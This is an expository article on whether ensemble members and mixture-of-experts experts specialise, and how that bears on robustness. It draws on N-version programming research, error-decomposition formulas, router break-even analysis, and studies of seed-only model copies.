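# Whether ensemble members specialise and how this affects robustness

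## What it means for ensemble members to specialise

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, called members, that together give a single answer. Ensembles tend to make fewer mistakes than their members. For example, if three classifiers each mislabel a different tenth of a set of photographs, a majority vote labels every photograph correctly. The members may be generalists, which all attempt the whole range of inputs, or specialists, which each become good at a different part of it. Researchers have only partly worked out how often members specialise and whether this makes an ensemble more reliable on hard or unfamiliar inputs.

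There are two ways to get one answer from several models. The first is to run them all and average their numerical outputs or count their votes. With neural networks, the usual version is the deep ensemble. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes training the same network several times on the same data with different random seeds, then averaging the probabilities that the copies assign to each label. The second way is to use a router, also known as a gate, which uses the input to select which member handles it or to set how much weight each member gets.

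A router chooses among large language models before any of them has run. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) also covers methods that combine the models' finished answers, and methods that merge segments of text while the models are still generating and feed the result back into them. Combining the finished answers of k models takes k times the computation, plus time to merge them, according to *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024). Routing adds only a small delay, but the result depends on the router's accuracy.

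Combining members' outputs and selecting one member per input also require different things of the members. Giacinto and Roli, who worked on image recognition, pointed out that combining relies on members whose errors are uncorrelated, and that such members can be very hard to design. They proposed selecting the most suitable classifier for each input instead. Selection does not require uncorrelated errors, but for each input it requires a member that classifies it correctly and a way to identify that member.

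A mixture of experts trains the router together with the members, which are called experts. In current language models, an expert is usually a block inside one layer of the network, not a complete model. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer that contains experts, the router scores every expert using the token's internal representation, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds their outputs in proportion to those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 48 layers with 128 experts in each and runs 8 of them per token, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters on each token. Kimi-K2 goes up to 384 experts (*Tying the Loop*, 2026). Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) that the design is now ubiquitous in large language models. Its main attraction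 is that it allows a bigger model for the same computation per token. Nothing in the design requires an expert to specialise in anything a person would recognise.

### Specialisation and diversity

Members can differ without specialising. For example, two classifiers that read road signs, A and B, might be tested on 20 photographs in each of four conditions. The table shows how many each gets right in three hypothetical cases, with A's score first.

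| Condition | Chance only, first test | Chance only, fresh test | A better everywhere | Each better somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 17 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 18 / 15 | 19 / 14 |
| Rain | 14 / 17 | 15 / 17 | 17 / 14 | 18 / 13 |
| Night | 16 / 14 | 16 / 15 | 16 / 13 | 13 / 18 |
| Snow | 15 / 16 | 16 / 14 | 15 / 12 | 12 / 17 |
| Total of 80 | 62 / 62 | 62 / 62 | 66 / 54 | 62 / 62 |

In the chance-only case, A and B are equally good in every condition, so all the differences between their scores are due to chance. Someone who saw only the first test would send clear and night photographs to A and the rest to B, and would expect 66 right. On fresh photographs this rule gets 62, the same as either member alone. When A is better in every condition, there is no reason to consult B. Dividing the photographs between the members helps only in the last column, where sending each condition to the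 stronger member gets 72 right if the leads hold up on fresh photographs.

All of these cases show diversity, meaning any difference between members' outputs or errors. Specialisation is narrower, and *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) defines it as stable relative strengths on different problems. The paper also gives a formula for members that don't specialise. If q is the probability that member m solves problem i, then log(q/(1−q)) = aᵢ + bₘ, where aᵢ is how easy the problem is and bₘ is how good the member is overall. Members that fit this formula differ only in overall quality. Specialisation is any additional effect specific to a particular member on a particular problem.

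The distinction matters because researchers often judge a pool of models by its oracle gap. An oracle is a hypothetical router that picks the member most likely to be right for each problem, and the gap is its score minus that of the best single member. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are high by luck, as in the first column of the table. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in their random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy got it right at least a tenth of the time. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best copy. They then pooled the 80 answers to each problem, randomly split them into five groups of 16, and recalculated the gap, which averaged 9.6 points. The remaining 1.7 points were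 too small a difference to tell from chance, though the test would have missed a modest real advantage about half the time.

Other oracle gaps shrink less on a fresh test. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing prompts among video-generation settings, picked the best setting for each prompt on one random seed and scored that choice on another. About 47% of the gap remained. So some oracle gaps are nearly all noise and others are about half real, and the size of a gap alone does not show which.

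### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness means that a model keeps working when its inputs get harder. People use the word for at least three measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a stock example called Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. A classifier can learn to rely on the background. If 95% of the photographs have the expected background, and the classifier gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the others, its average accuracy is 96.1%. On new photographs where only half the birds are on the expected background, its average accuracy drops to 79%.

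Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group, which for this classifier is 60%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports this measure. Accuracy under shift equals worst-group accuracy when the test set contains only the worst group. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tests ensembles on a scale of shift from 0, the ordinary mix of classes, to 1, where the test set contains only the class the ensemble performs worst on. Shift can also bring in inputs unlike any group in the training data, and worst-group accuracy doesn't measure performance on those.

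Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly after an attacker has altered them within set limits, for example by changing each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. An input x with correct answer y counts only if the model f gives f(x + d) = y for every permitted change d. In practice, testers search for a harmful d, often by following the model's gradients, so the hard inputs are tailored to that model.

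Good results on one measurement are weak evidence about another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared classifiers of handwritten digits under shearing, a slanting distortion. Two of them had similar accuracy on sheared digits, but one was significantly less robust when tested for whether any shear within the limit could change its answer. Improving results on one measurement can even worsen them on another. Wang, Pan and Wang describe how training against attacks may make a model rely more on cues such as the background, which makes it perform worse under shift. They also found exceptions, for instance when the link between cue and label in the training data was only moderate.

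Averaging cancels errors that ensemble members do not share but leaves the shared ones in place, so how much it helps depends on which inputs are tested. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites several studies in which ensembles beat single models under shift, one of them across several levels of image corruption. Results across demographic groups are mixed. Schweighofer and colleagues found that ten-member ensembles raised accuracy on every face-analysis task they tried. When the task was to judge age, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on one dataset, but the difference between men and women in how often the model gave the positive label also grew by 2.2 points. They attribute such effects to members disagreeing more on some groups than on others, which means averaging can improve predictions more for those groups.

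*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), by contrast, found that plain deep ensembles helped the worst-performing groups most, and increasingly so as the images got more corrupted. This contradicts the result from Schweighofer and colleagues less than it seems to, because *FAIR-Ensemble* mostly compared accuracy on hard and easy classes, while they compared rates between people of different age, gender or race. A gap in those rates can widen while accuracy improves for everyone. Still, ensembling doesn't guarantee good accuracy for the worst group. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a simple linear ensemble had a worst-group accuracy of zero on one dataset.

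Specialisation can improve accuracy on the worst group, but it also makes the system depend on its router, which can make it easier to attack. In the last column of the road-sign table, perfect routing raises the score on the worst condition from 12 or 13 out of 20 to 17. A router that always picked the wrong member would get 52 of 80 right, compared with 62 for either member alone. An attacker who can flip the router's choice may therefore not need to fool the better member. Shift can also affect routing. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of ordinary text, the routers in the language models they studied became less confident about which experts to use.

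### Two measures of specialisation

The first measure looks at one member at a time. Divide the inputs into R kinds, or regimes, and let a be the list of shares of the member's activity that fall in each. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, defines the specialisation index as

SI = 1 − H(a)/log R,

where H(a) = −Σ aᵣ log aᵣ is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the shares are equal. Even activity gives 0, and activity in a single regime gives 1.

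A member that divides its activity among four regimes in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an SI of 0.32. With natural logarithms, the first share contributes 0.250 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.230 each, so H = 0.940. Since log 4 = 1.386, SI = 1 − 0.940/1.386 = 0.32. A member that splits its time evenly between two regimes and is inactive in the other two scores higher, at 0.5, because the index is higher when regimes are left out altogether. Scores should be compared with the random baseline, which Li puts at about 0.13, rather than with zero. Li's competing learners averaged 0.75. With four regimes, a member would need about 93% of its activity in one to reach that score, if the rest were evenly spread.

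The index has two weaknesses. First, it measures where a member is active rather than how skilled it is there. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* shows the same problem in wasps. In Li's experiments, a learner's share in a regime grows when it beats the others there, so the share is closer to a measure of skill, but it is still not a measure of accuracy. Second, the index ignores what the other members do. If all members concentrate on the same regime, each scores 1 even though they have not divided the regimes among themselves.

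A second measure, from *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022), avoids that problem by looking at the whole system. It uses a table with a row for each kind of input and a column for each expert, where each entry is the probability that the expert handles that kind. In a perfect division, every row and every column has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The score is the distance from the actual table to the nearest perfect one, so 0 is best. For example, with two kinds and two experts, if the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the nearest perfect table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the absolute differences add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The sum would be 2 if the experts shared everything evenly, or if one expert handled every input. Mittal and colleagues then rescale the sum, and for larger tables they use a standard matching algorithm to find the nearest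 perfect table without trying them all.

This measure can only be used when the true kinds of input are known. Mittal and colleagues knew them because they generated the data from explicit rules, with as many experts as rules. Real text has no such list, so *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses subject areas instead. It takes the tokens of one subject and measures how far their spread over the E experts in a layer departs from even use. This equals log E − H, the entropy index before dividing by log E. On medical questions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. A model could favour the same few experts for every subject, so *DBES* adds a score for how little the subjects overlap in the experts they use.

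Subject areas may be the wrong categories, though. *RouterInterp* (2026) grouped the text features that predict when an expert becomes active, and found about 11 separate clusters per expert in each of the two language models examined. Such an expert could do several narrow jobs consistently and still look like a generalist when its activity is sorted by school subject. The tokens an expert receives may also differ from the tokens its output makes more likely, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores the two separately and compares them. Neither score measures whether the expert processes its tokens better than another expert would have.

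### Three questions

Much of the confusion about specialised ensembles comes from conflating three questions: whether the members differ, whether their differences are stable strengths, and whether the system can use those strengths. Any disagreement between members shows that they differ. Showing that the differences are stable strengths requires fresh data and a comparison that allows for one member simply being better. Even a real oracle gap does not answer the third question, because it shows only that the right answers exist somewhere in the pool. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) stresses that such a gap does not show that any rule could find them before the correct answers are known.

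A router may not gain from differences between members, even when neither chance nor overall quality explains those differences. Cakiroglu and colleagues' test found such differences when they added five copies of a smaller model to their original five, but none of the routers they tried gained anything. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), the oracle beat the best single model by 11 to 37 percentage points on five benchmarks, while the leading routers scored close to one another and below the oracle.

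## When dividing the work can reduce failures

A second member helps only on inputs where the first one fails and the second does not. How often that happens depends on how much their failures overlap. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this overlap for ordinary software in the 1980s. In their method, N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal of this method to 1978. Cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are trying it again.

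The method should reduce failures most if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one input in a million.

### Coincident failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this is too optimistic, even when the teams never communicate. Let a(x) be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability a(x)². For an input drawn at random, the probability is the average of this square:

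E[a²] = E[a]² + Var(a).

The first term is what the result would be if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of a across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

The variance term can be much larger than the first term. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and the chance that a version fails on them ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures.

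Majority voting has the same problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, where no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 if failures were independent. When most programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of programs fail on it, a majority vote fails 65% of the time with three programs and 68% with five.

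Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made by different methods, for instance with different programming languages or testing regimes. If method A gives failure probabilities a(x) and method B gives b(x), then

P(both fail) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If two versions are made by the same method, b = a and their covariance is Var(a), which can't be negative, so only versions made by different methods can do better than independence on average.

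For an ensemble, the method is everything that shapes a member during training, such as its data and architecture. Copies that differ only in their random seed share one method. The failures of two such copies may still overlap less than independent failures would, but only by chance.

A simple example shows how much negative covariance can reduce joint failures. Suppose inputs come from two equally common regions. A generalist fails on 10% of inputs in each region. Specialist A fails on 2% in region 1 and 30% in region 2, and specialist B has the reverse failure rates. Assume members fail independently within each region. The table shows how often both members of a pair fail.

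| Pair | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall | Product of averages | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Two specialists like A | 0.04% | 9% | 4.52% | 2.56% | +1.96% |
| A and B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.56% | −1.96% |

Each specialist fails on 16% of inputs overall, which is much worse than a generalist, but A and B fail together less often than two generalists do because their weak regions differ. If a specialist fails at rate s in its own region and w in the other, and a generalist fails at rate g in both, the specialists fail together less often only when s × w is below g². With s at 2% and g at 10%, the advantage disappears once w reaches 50%.

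Assuming independence within a region is also optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into a part between regions and a part within them, and they expect the second part to be positive in most cases because each region has its own easy and hard inputs. At worst, the weaker specialist fails on every input where the stronger one fails, and A and B fail together on 2% of inputs, compared with 10% for two generalists in the same worst case.

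### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

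The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

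The common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when numbers have limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

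Majority voting still reduced failures about 17-fold. The programs failed on 0.07% of tests on average, and groups of three failed on 0.004%, according to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of tests, so the actual rate was about 40 times higher. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

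The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment tested classroom programmers following a casual process. They said that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

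Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, so Knight and Leveson thought it left less room for diversity than their own short one.

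The best evidence in the dispute came from a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 tests. Its development method was close to the one UCLA favoured, and one of the critics took part. The results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently, although voting among three versions cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. This answers the objection that independence failed only because of a careless process. It leaves open whether a better process affects shared failures, and Knight and Leveson said there was no experimental data on that. Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called fault correlation debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

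Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify assuming independent failures when the required failure rate is extremely low. According to Littlewood and colleagues, being 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For less than one failure in a billion uses, the same calculation gives about 4.6 billion tests.

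There is less evidence for negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation between methods in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment on deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and they saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Negative correlation is therefore possible, but a designer has to measure it.

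### Choosing between two answers

The 0.6% in the two-region example is the system's failure rate only if the system succeeds whenever either member does. This is true of a nuclear plant with two protection channels, where either channel can order a shutdown on its own, and of a program that writes mathematical proofs and can submit two attempts to a proof checker. But when two image classifiers disagree, the system has to choose between them, and a specialist picked at random fails 16% of the time.

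Specialists can do worse than generalists under majority voting. If the generalist joins A and B to break ties, the majority fails on 3.7% of inputs, compared with 2.8% for three generalists. In each region, one member fails 30% of the time, and when it does, one more failure is enough to lose the vote. This is partly because the specialists are worse on average, but Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can harm a two-out-of-three vote even when all the methods are equally reliable.

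A router can do better. Suppose it sends a share e of inputs to the wrong specialist, regardless of how hard they are. The system then fails on

2% × (1 − e) + 30% × e = 2% + 28% × e.

This is less than the generalist's 10% only if e is below 8/28, or about 28.6%. The failure rate is 3.4% if the router is wrong 5% of the time, but rises to 11.3% if it is wrong a third of the time, which makes the generalist the better choice.

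In general, the router's error rate has to stay below (g − s)/(w − s). This limit is lower when the specialists gain little in their own regions or lose a lot outside them. If A and B failed 8% of the time in their own regions instead of 2%, the limit would drop from 28.6% to 9.1%.

The average also hides where the router errs. Suppose the router never errs in region 1 but errs on half of region 2. Its overall error is 25%, and the system fails on 9% of inputs, fewer than the generalist. But the system fails on 16% of region 2, so its worst-group accuracy is lower than the generalist's. If more of the inputs then come from region 2, the system's average accuracy falls as well.

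An attacker who controls the routing can raise failures to 30%, and one who can also fool the chosen specialist can raise them further.

### Average error and spread

When members produce numbers, the system can average them instead of choosing one. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, related the benefit to how much the members disagree. Let f₁ to f_M be the outputs of M members, f̄ their average and y the correct answer. Each member's error is

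fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears because the deviations from the average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the average of its members' squared errors minus the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. Calculating the spread doesn't require the correct answers, and Krogh and Vedelsby define it on unlabelled data.

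Since spread is never negative, the ensemble can't do worse than its average member, but it can easily do worse than its best one. Suppose that on an input from region 1, A is off by 1 and B is off by 5 in the same direction. Their average is off by 3, so its squared error is 9, which is the members' average squared error of 13 minus a spread of 4. If they err in opposite directions, the average is off by 2 and its squared error is 4. A alone has a squared error of 1 in both cases, so a router that sent region 1 inputs to A would beat the average.

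*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a blend of about 15 types of model, with weights fitted to held-out predictions. The blend ranked first on 26 of 37 datasets, but on one classification dataset it scored 45.2%, while CatBoost, one of the methods in the blend, scored 62.6% alone.

By the formula, more spread reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average error rises by less than the spread does. Suppose we add some amount to one member's output and subtract the same amount from another's. Their average stays the same, and so does the ensemble's error. If this increases the spread, it increases the members' average error by exactly as much. Training methods that reward disagreement therefore have to balance it against the members' accuracy.

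*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in ensembles classifying handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units disagreed more than networks with 100. The ensemble of larger networks still made better predictions because its members were much better individually. Adding more members of the same kind to an ensemble of decision trees left average member quality unchanged, and all the improvement came from diversity.

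Wood and colleagues generalise the formula in two ways. They average over possible training sets, which splits the members' average error into bias, the error of a typical member, and variance, the amount by which members change with the training data. Leaving aside noise in the labels, this gives

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity.

They also extend it beyond squared error to many other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The method of combining members has to match the loss. Squared error requires the ordinary average, while cross-entropy requires a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Deep ensembles use the ordinary average, so they don't fit the cross-entropy version exactly.

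No such formula exists for counting right and wrong answers. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever the combining rule, the benefit then depends on the correct labels as well as on how much the members disagree. For example, when three classifiers vote two to one, they disagree equally whether the majority is right or wrong, but voting helps only if the majority is right. A correct majority lowers the error from the members' average of 1/3 to 0, while a wrong majority raises it from 2/3 to 1.

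### How accurate a router must be

Calculating the break-even point for the two-region router required knowing each specialist's failure rates. Cakiroglu and colleagues derive a more general break-even point for any pool of members. They count a problem as covered when a member's success rate on it reaches a threshold t, which can take any value. L is the oracle gap in coverage, and D is the share of problems on which at least one member reaches t and at least one does not.

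The choice of member matters only on the problems in D. On all others, either every member reaches the threshold or none does. Let e_D be the share of problems in D for which the router picks a member below the threshold. The router then covers D × e_D fewer problems than the oracle. Since the oracle covers L more than the best member, the router's gain over the best member is

gain = L − D × e_D.

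The router is worth using only if e_D, its error rate on the problems where the choice matters, is below L/D. In the five-copy pool, those problems made up 23.3% of the total (D) and the gap (L) was 11.3 points, so a router could apparently be wrong on 48% of those problems and still break even. That limit is only as reliable as the estimate of L, and chance could explain most of that estimate.

The identity also shows how much of the potential gain in the two-region example a router can achieve. Suppose each member always gives the same answer to the same input, so that coverage is just accuracy. Exactly one of A and B is right on 2% × 70% + 98% × 30% = 30.8% of inputs, so D is 30.8%. Both are wrong on 0.6%, so the oracle scores 99.4%. The best specialist scores 84%, so L is 15.4 points. A router therefore beats the best specialist if e_D is below 50%.

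Beating the generalist is harder. Because it is outside the pool, its score has to replace the best member's in the calculation. The oracle leads it by only 9.4 points, so e_D has to be below 9.4/30.8, or 30.5%. This is the same break-even point as the 28.6% above, but the earlier figure counts inputs sent to the wrong region's specialist, while this one counts wrong answers on inputs where one specialist was right.

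Even a router that always recognises the region fails on 2% of inputs, while the oracle fails on 0.6%. The difference comes from the 1.4% of inputs on which the region's specialist is wrong and the other one happens to be right. To close that gap, the router would need to recognise the inputs on which a specialist fails in its own region.

### Picking a member at random

A system without a good router can pick a member at random for each answer. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove a minimum for how well this works with M members:

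coverage of the random mixture at threshold t ≥ coverage of the oracle at threshold M × t.

If the oracle covers a problem at M × t, some member solves it with probability at least M × t. The mixture picks that member 1/M of the time, so it succeeds with probability at least t even if all the other members always fail. No factor smaller than M works for every pool, because sometimes only one member can solve a problem.

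The guarantee is most useful at low thresholds. With two members, it compares the mixture at a 10% threshold with the oracle at 20%, and it has no force once the mixture's threshold exceeds 50%. A low threshold can be enough if the system can generate many answers and check each one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts will include at least one right answer 88% of the time.

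The mixture can also do much better than its guarantee. Suppose that A's and B's answers vary between attempts, and that each specialist has a 98% chance of success on each input in its own region and a 70% chance on each input in the other. Picking between them at random succeeds 84% of the time in both regions, which is better than either specialist in its weak region but worse than the generalist's 90%. An attacker who could force a 30% failure rate by misdirecting a router could not do so here, as long as the attacker can't control the random choice.

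## Whether separately trained members specialise on their own

The two-region example assumed that A and B were already specialists. In practice, engineers usually train each ensemble member on the whole task, independently of the others. Any specialisation then has to come from differences in training, which can be as small as a new random seed or as large as a different dataset.

The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training examples. Copies that differ only in their seeds share one method in Littlewood and Miller's sense, so only luck can make one copy better on photographs taken at night and another better on photographs taken in snow. If the difference persisted on new photographs, a router could use it.

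### Copies that differ only in their seed

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often two networks gave the same photograph different labels. Snapshots of one network from different points in its training mostly agreed. Networks trained from different random seeds disagreed far more, although they were about equally accurate. Fort and colleagues explain this with a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the training error. Training goes downhill from a random starting point, so different seeds lead to different valleys, and networks from different valleys make different predictions.

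The copies disagreed even more on unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the disagreement between copies was 0.384 on a scale where zero means identical predictions, compared with 0.153 between snapshots of one network. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses the landscape to explain why deep ensembles work.

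These results are evidence of diversity, but Fort and colleagues did not test for specialisation, meaning whether a copy that did well on some images also did well on others of the same kind. The copies also disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. For example, with ten classes and unrelated errors, two networks that each label 90% of images correctly should disagree on about 19% of images.

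In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They then stress-tested the copies under distribution shift, using heavily distorted versions of the test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

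| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Chance can't explain the result for pixelated images, because with 50,000 test images, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation below 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the correlations between a copy's accuracy on one distortion and its accuracy on another, or on ordinary images, were all too weak to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if each copy had its own strengths and weaknesses across distortions. But the strengths are modest. If the copies' scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 would label about 25% of the pixelated images correctly,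 far below its score on ordinary ones.

The medical examples from D'Amour and colleagues gave weaker evidence. Ten copies of a classifier for retinal photographs performed similarly on the camera types in the training data but varied more on a type absent from that data. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on four skin types, in an analysis they call exploratory. The copies' accuracy varied by clearly more than chance on only one of the four types (p = 0.03).

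On ordinary test data, most of the difference between seeds is noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and split the test images into two halves. With full training, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half were on average only 0.02 percentage points better than the other networks on the second. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

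Jordan also checked whether networks that labelled one image correctly were more likely to label another correctly. In one pair, about 36.2% of the networks labelled the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If these successes were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. Only five pairs in the test set differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points. A network that was much better than the others at horses, for example, would tend to get many horse pictures right together, so large strengths like this would show up as correlations between images. The check could miss small strengths spread over many images.

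Jordan found two exceptions where some seeds were really better than others: unstable training, and shift between the training and test data. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' results. Training data tightly constrains how a network handles familiar images but only loosely constrains how it handles pixelated ones, so the seed has more influence on the pixelated ones. Using these differences in a router would require labelled examples of the shift to identify which copy handles it well.

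### How chance creates an oracle gap

Language models add another source of noise, because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Cakiroglu and colleagues, whose five copies had the 11.3-point oracle gap, designed their experiment to account for this noise. All five copies started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, and trained on the same 400 geometry problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On the 240 test problems, the copies answered correctly between 35.5% and 37.6% of the time.

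Estimation error can create a false gap between the oracle and a fixed copy even when the copies are identical. Suppose all five copies have a 6% chance of solving some problem, so none of them covers it at the 10% threshold. The experimenter estimates that chance from 16 answers, and two correct answers are enough for an estimate above 10%. Any one copy gets at least two right about 25% of the time, but at least one of the five does so about 76% of the time. Since the oracle uses whichever copy has the highest estimate on each problem, it appears to cover this one three times as often as a fixed copy does.

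A bigger pool makes the effect worse, because there are more estimates to choose from. Going from two copies to five widened the measured gap by 5.8 points, and chance alone would have widened it by 5.1.

To test for this, Cakiroglu and colleagues randomly reassign the 80 answers to each problem among the copies and recalculate the gap, repeating the process 2,000 times. This preserves each problem's difficulty, since the number of right answers doesn't change, but breaks the link between answers and copies. In their example, 10 of the 80 answers to a problem are right, and the best copy has four of them. About half of all random reassignments give some copy four or more, so this result is little evidence that the copy is especially good at that problem.

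A copy that is slightly better at everything could also create a larger gap than this test allows for, so a second version also fixes each copy's total number of right answers. This version corresponds to the formula for members that differ only in overall quality.

The table shows the simpler test's results at four thresholds. The last column comes from a separate check in which Cakiroglu and colleagues picked members using half of each copy's answers and scored them on the other half.

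| Threshold | Oracle gap | Average gap from chance | Random deals with a gap at least as large | Gap on separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 points | 12.5 points | 3.6% | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 11.3 points | 9.6 points | 7.4% | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 7.5 points | 7.8 points | 67% | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 7.5 points | 8.0 points | 75% | −0.2 points |

At the 10% threshold, neither version of the test found a gap clearly larger than chance would produce. The result at 5% looks more like a real advantage, but it was one of 156 tests that Cakiroglu and colleagues ran on their lightly trained pools, some of which would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, no result for copies that differed only in their seed remained significant.

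The test could have missed a real advantage. In simulations, each version of the test detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time and almost never detected a gap of 2 points. When the simulated true gap was at least 2 points, subtracting the chance gap from the measured gap recovered only 14% to 35% of it. So although the measured gap exceeded chance by only 1.7 points, the true gap could easily be 5.

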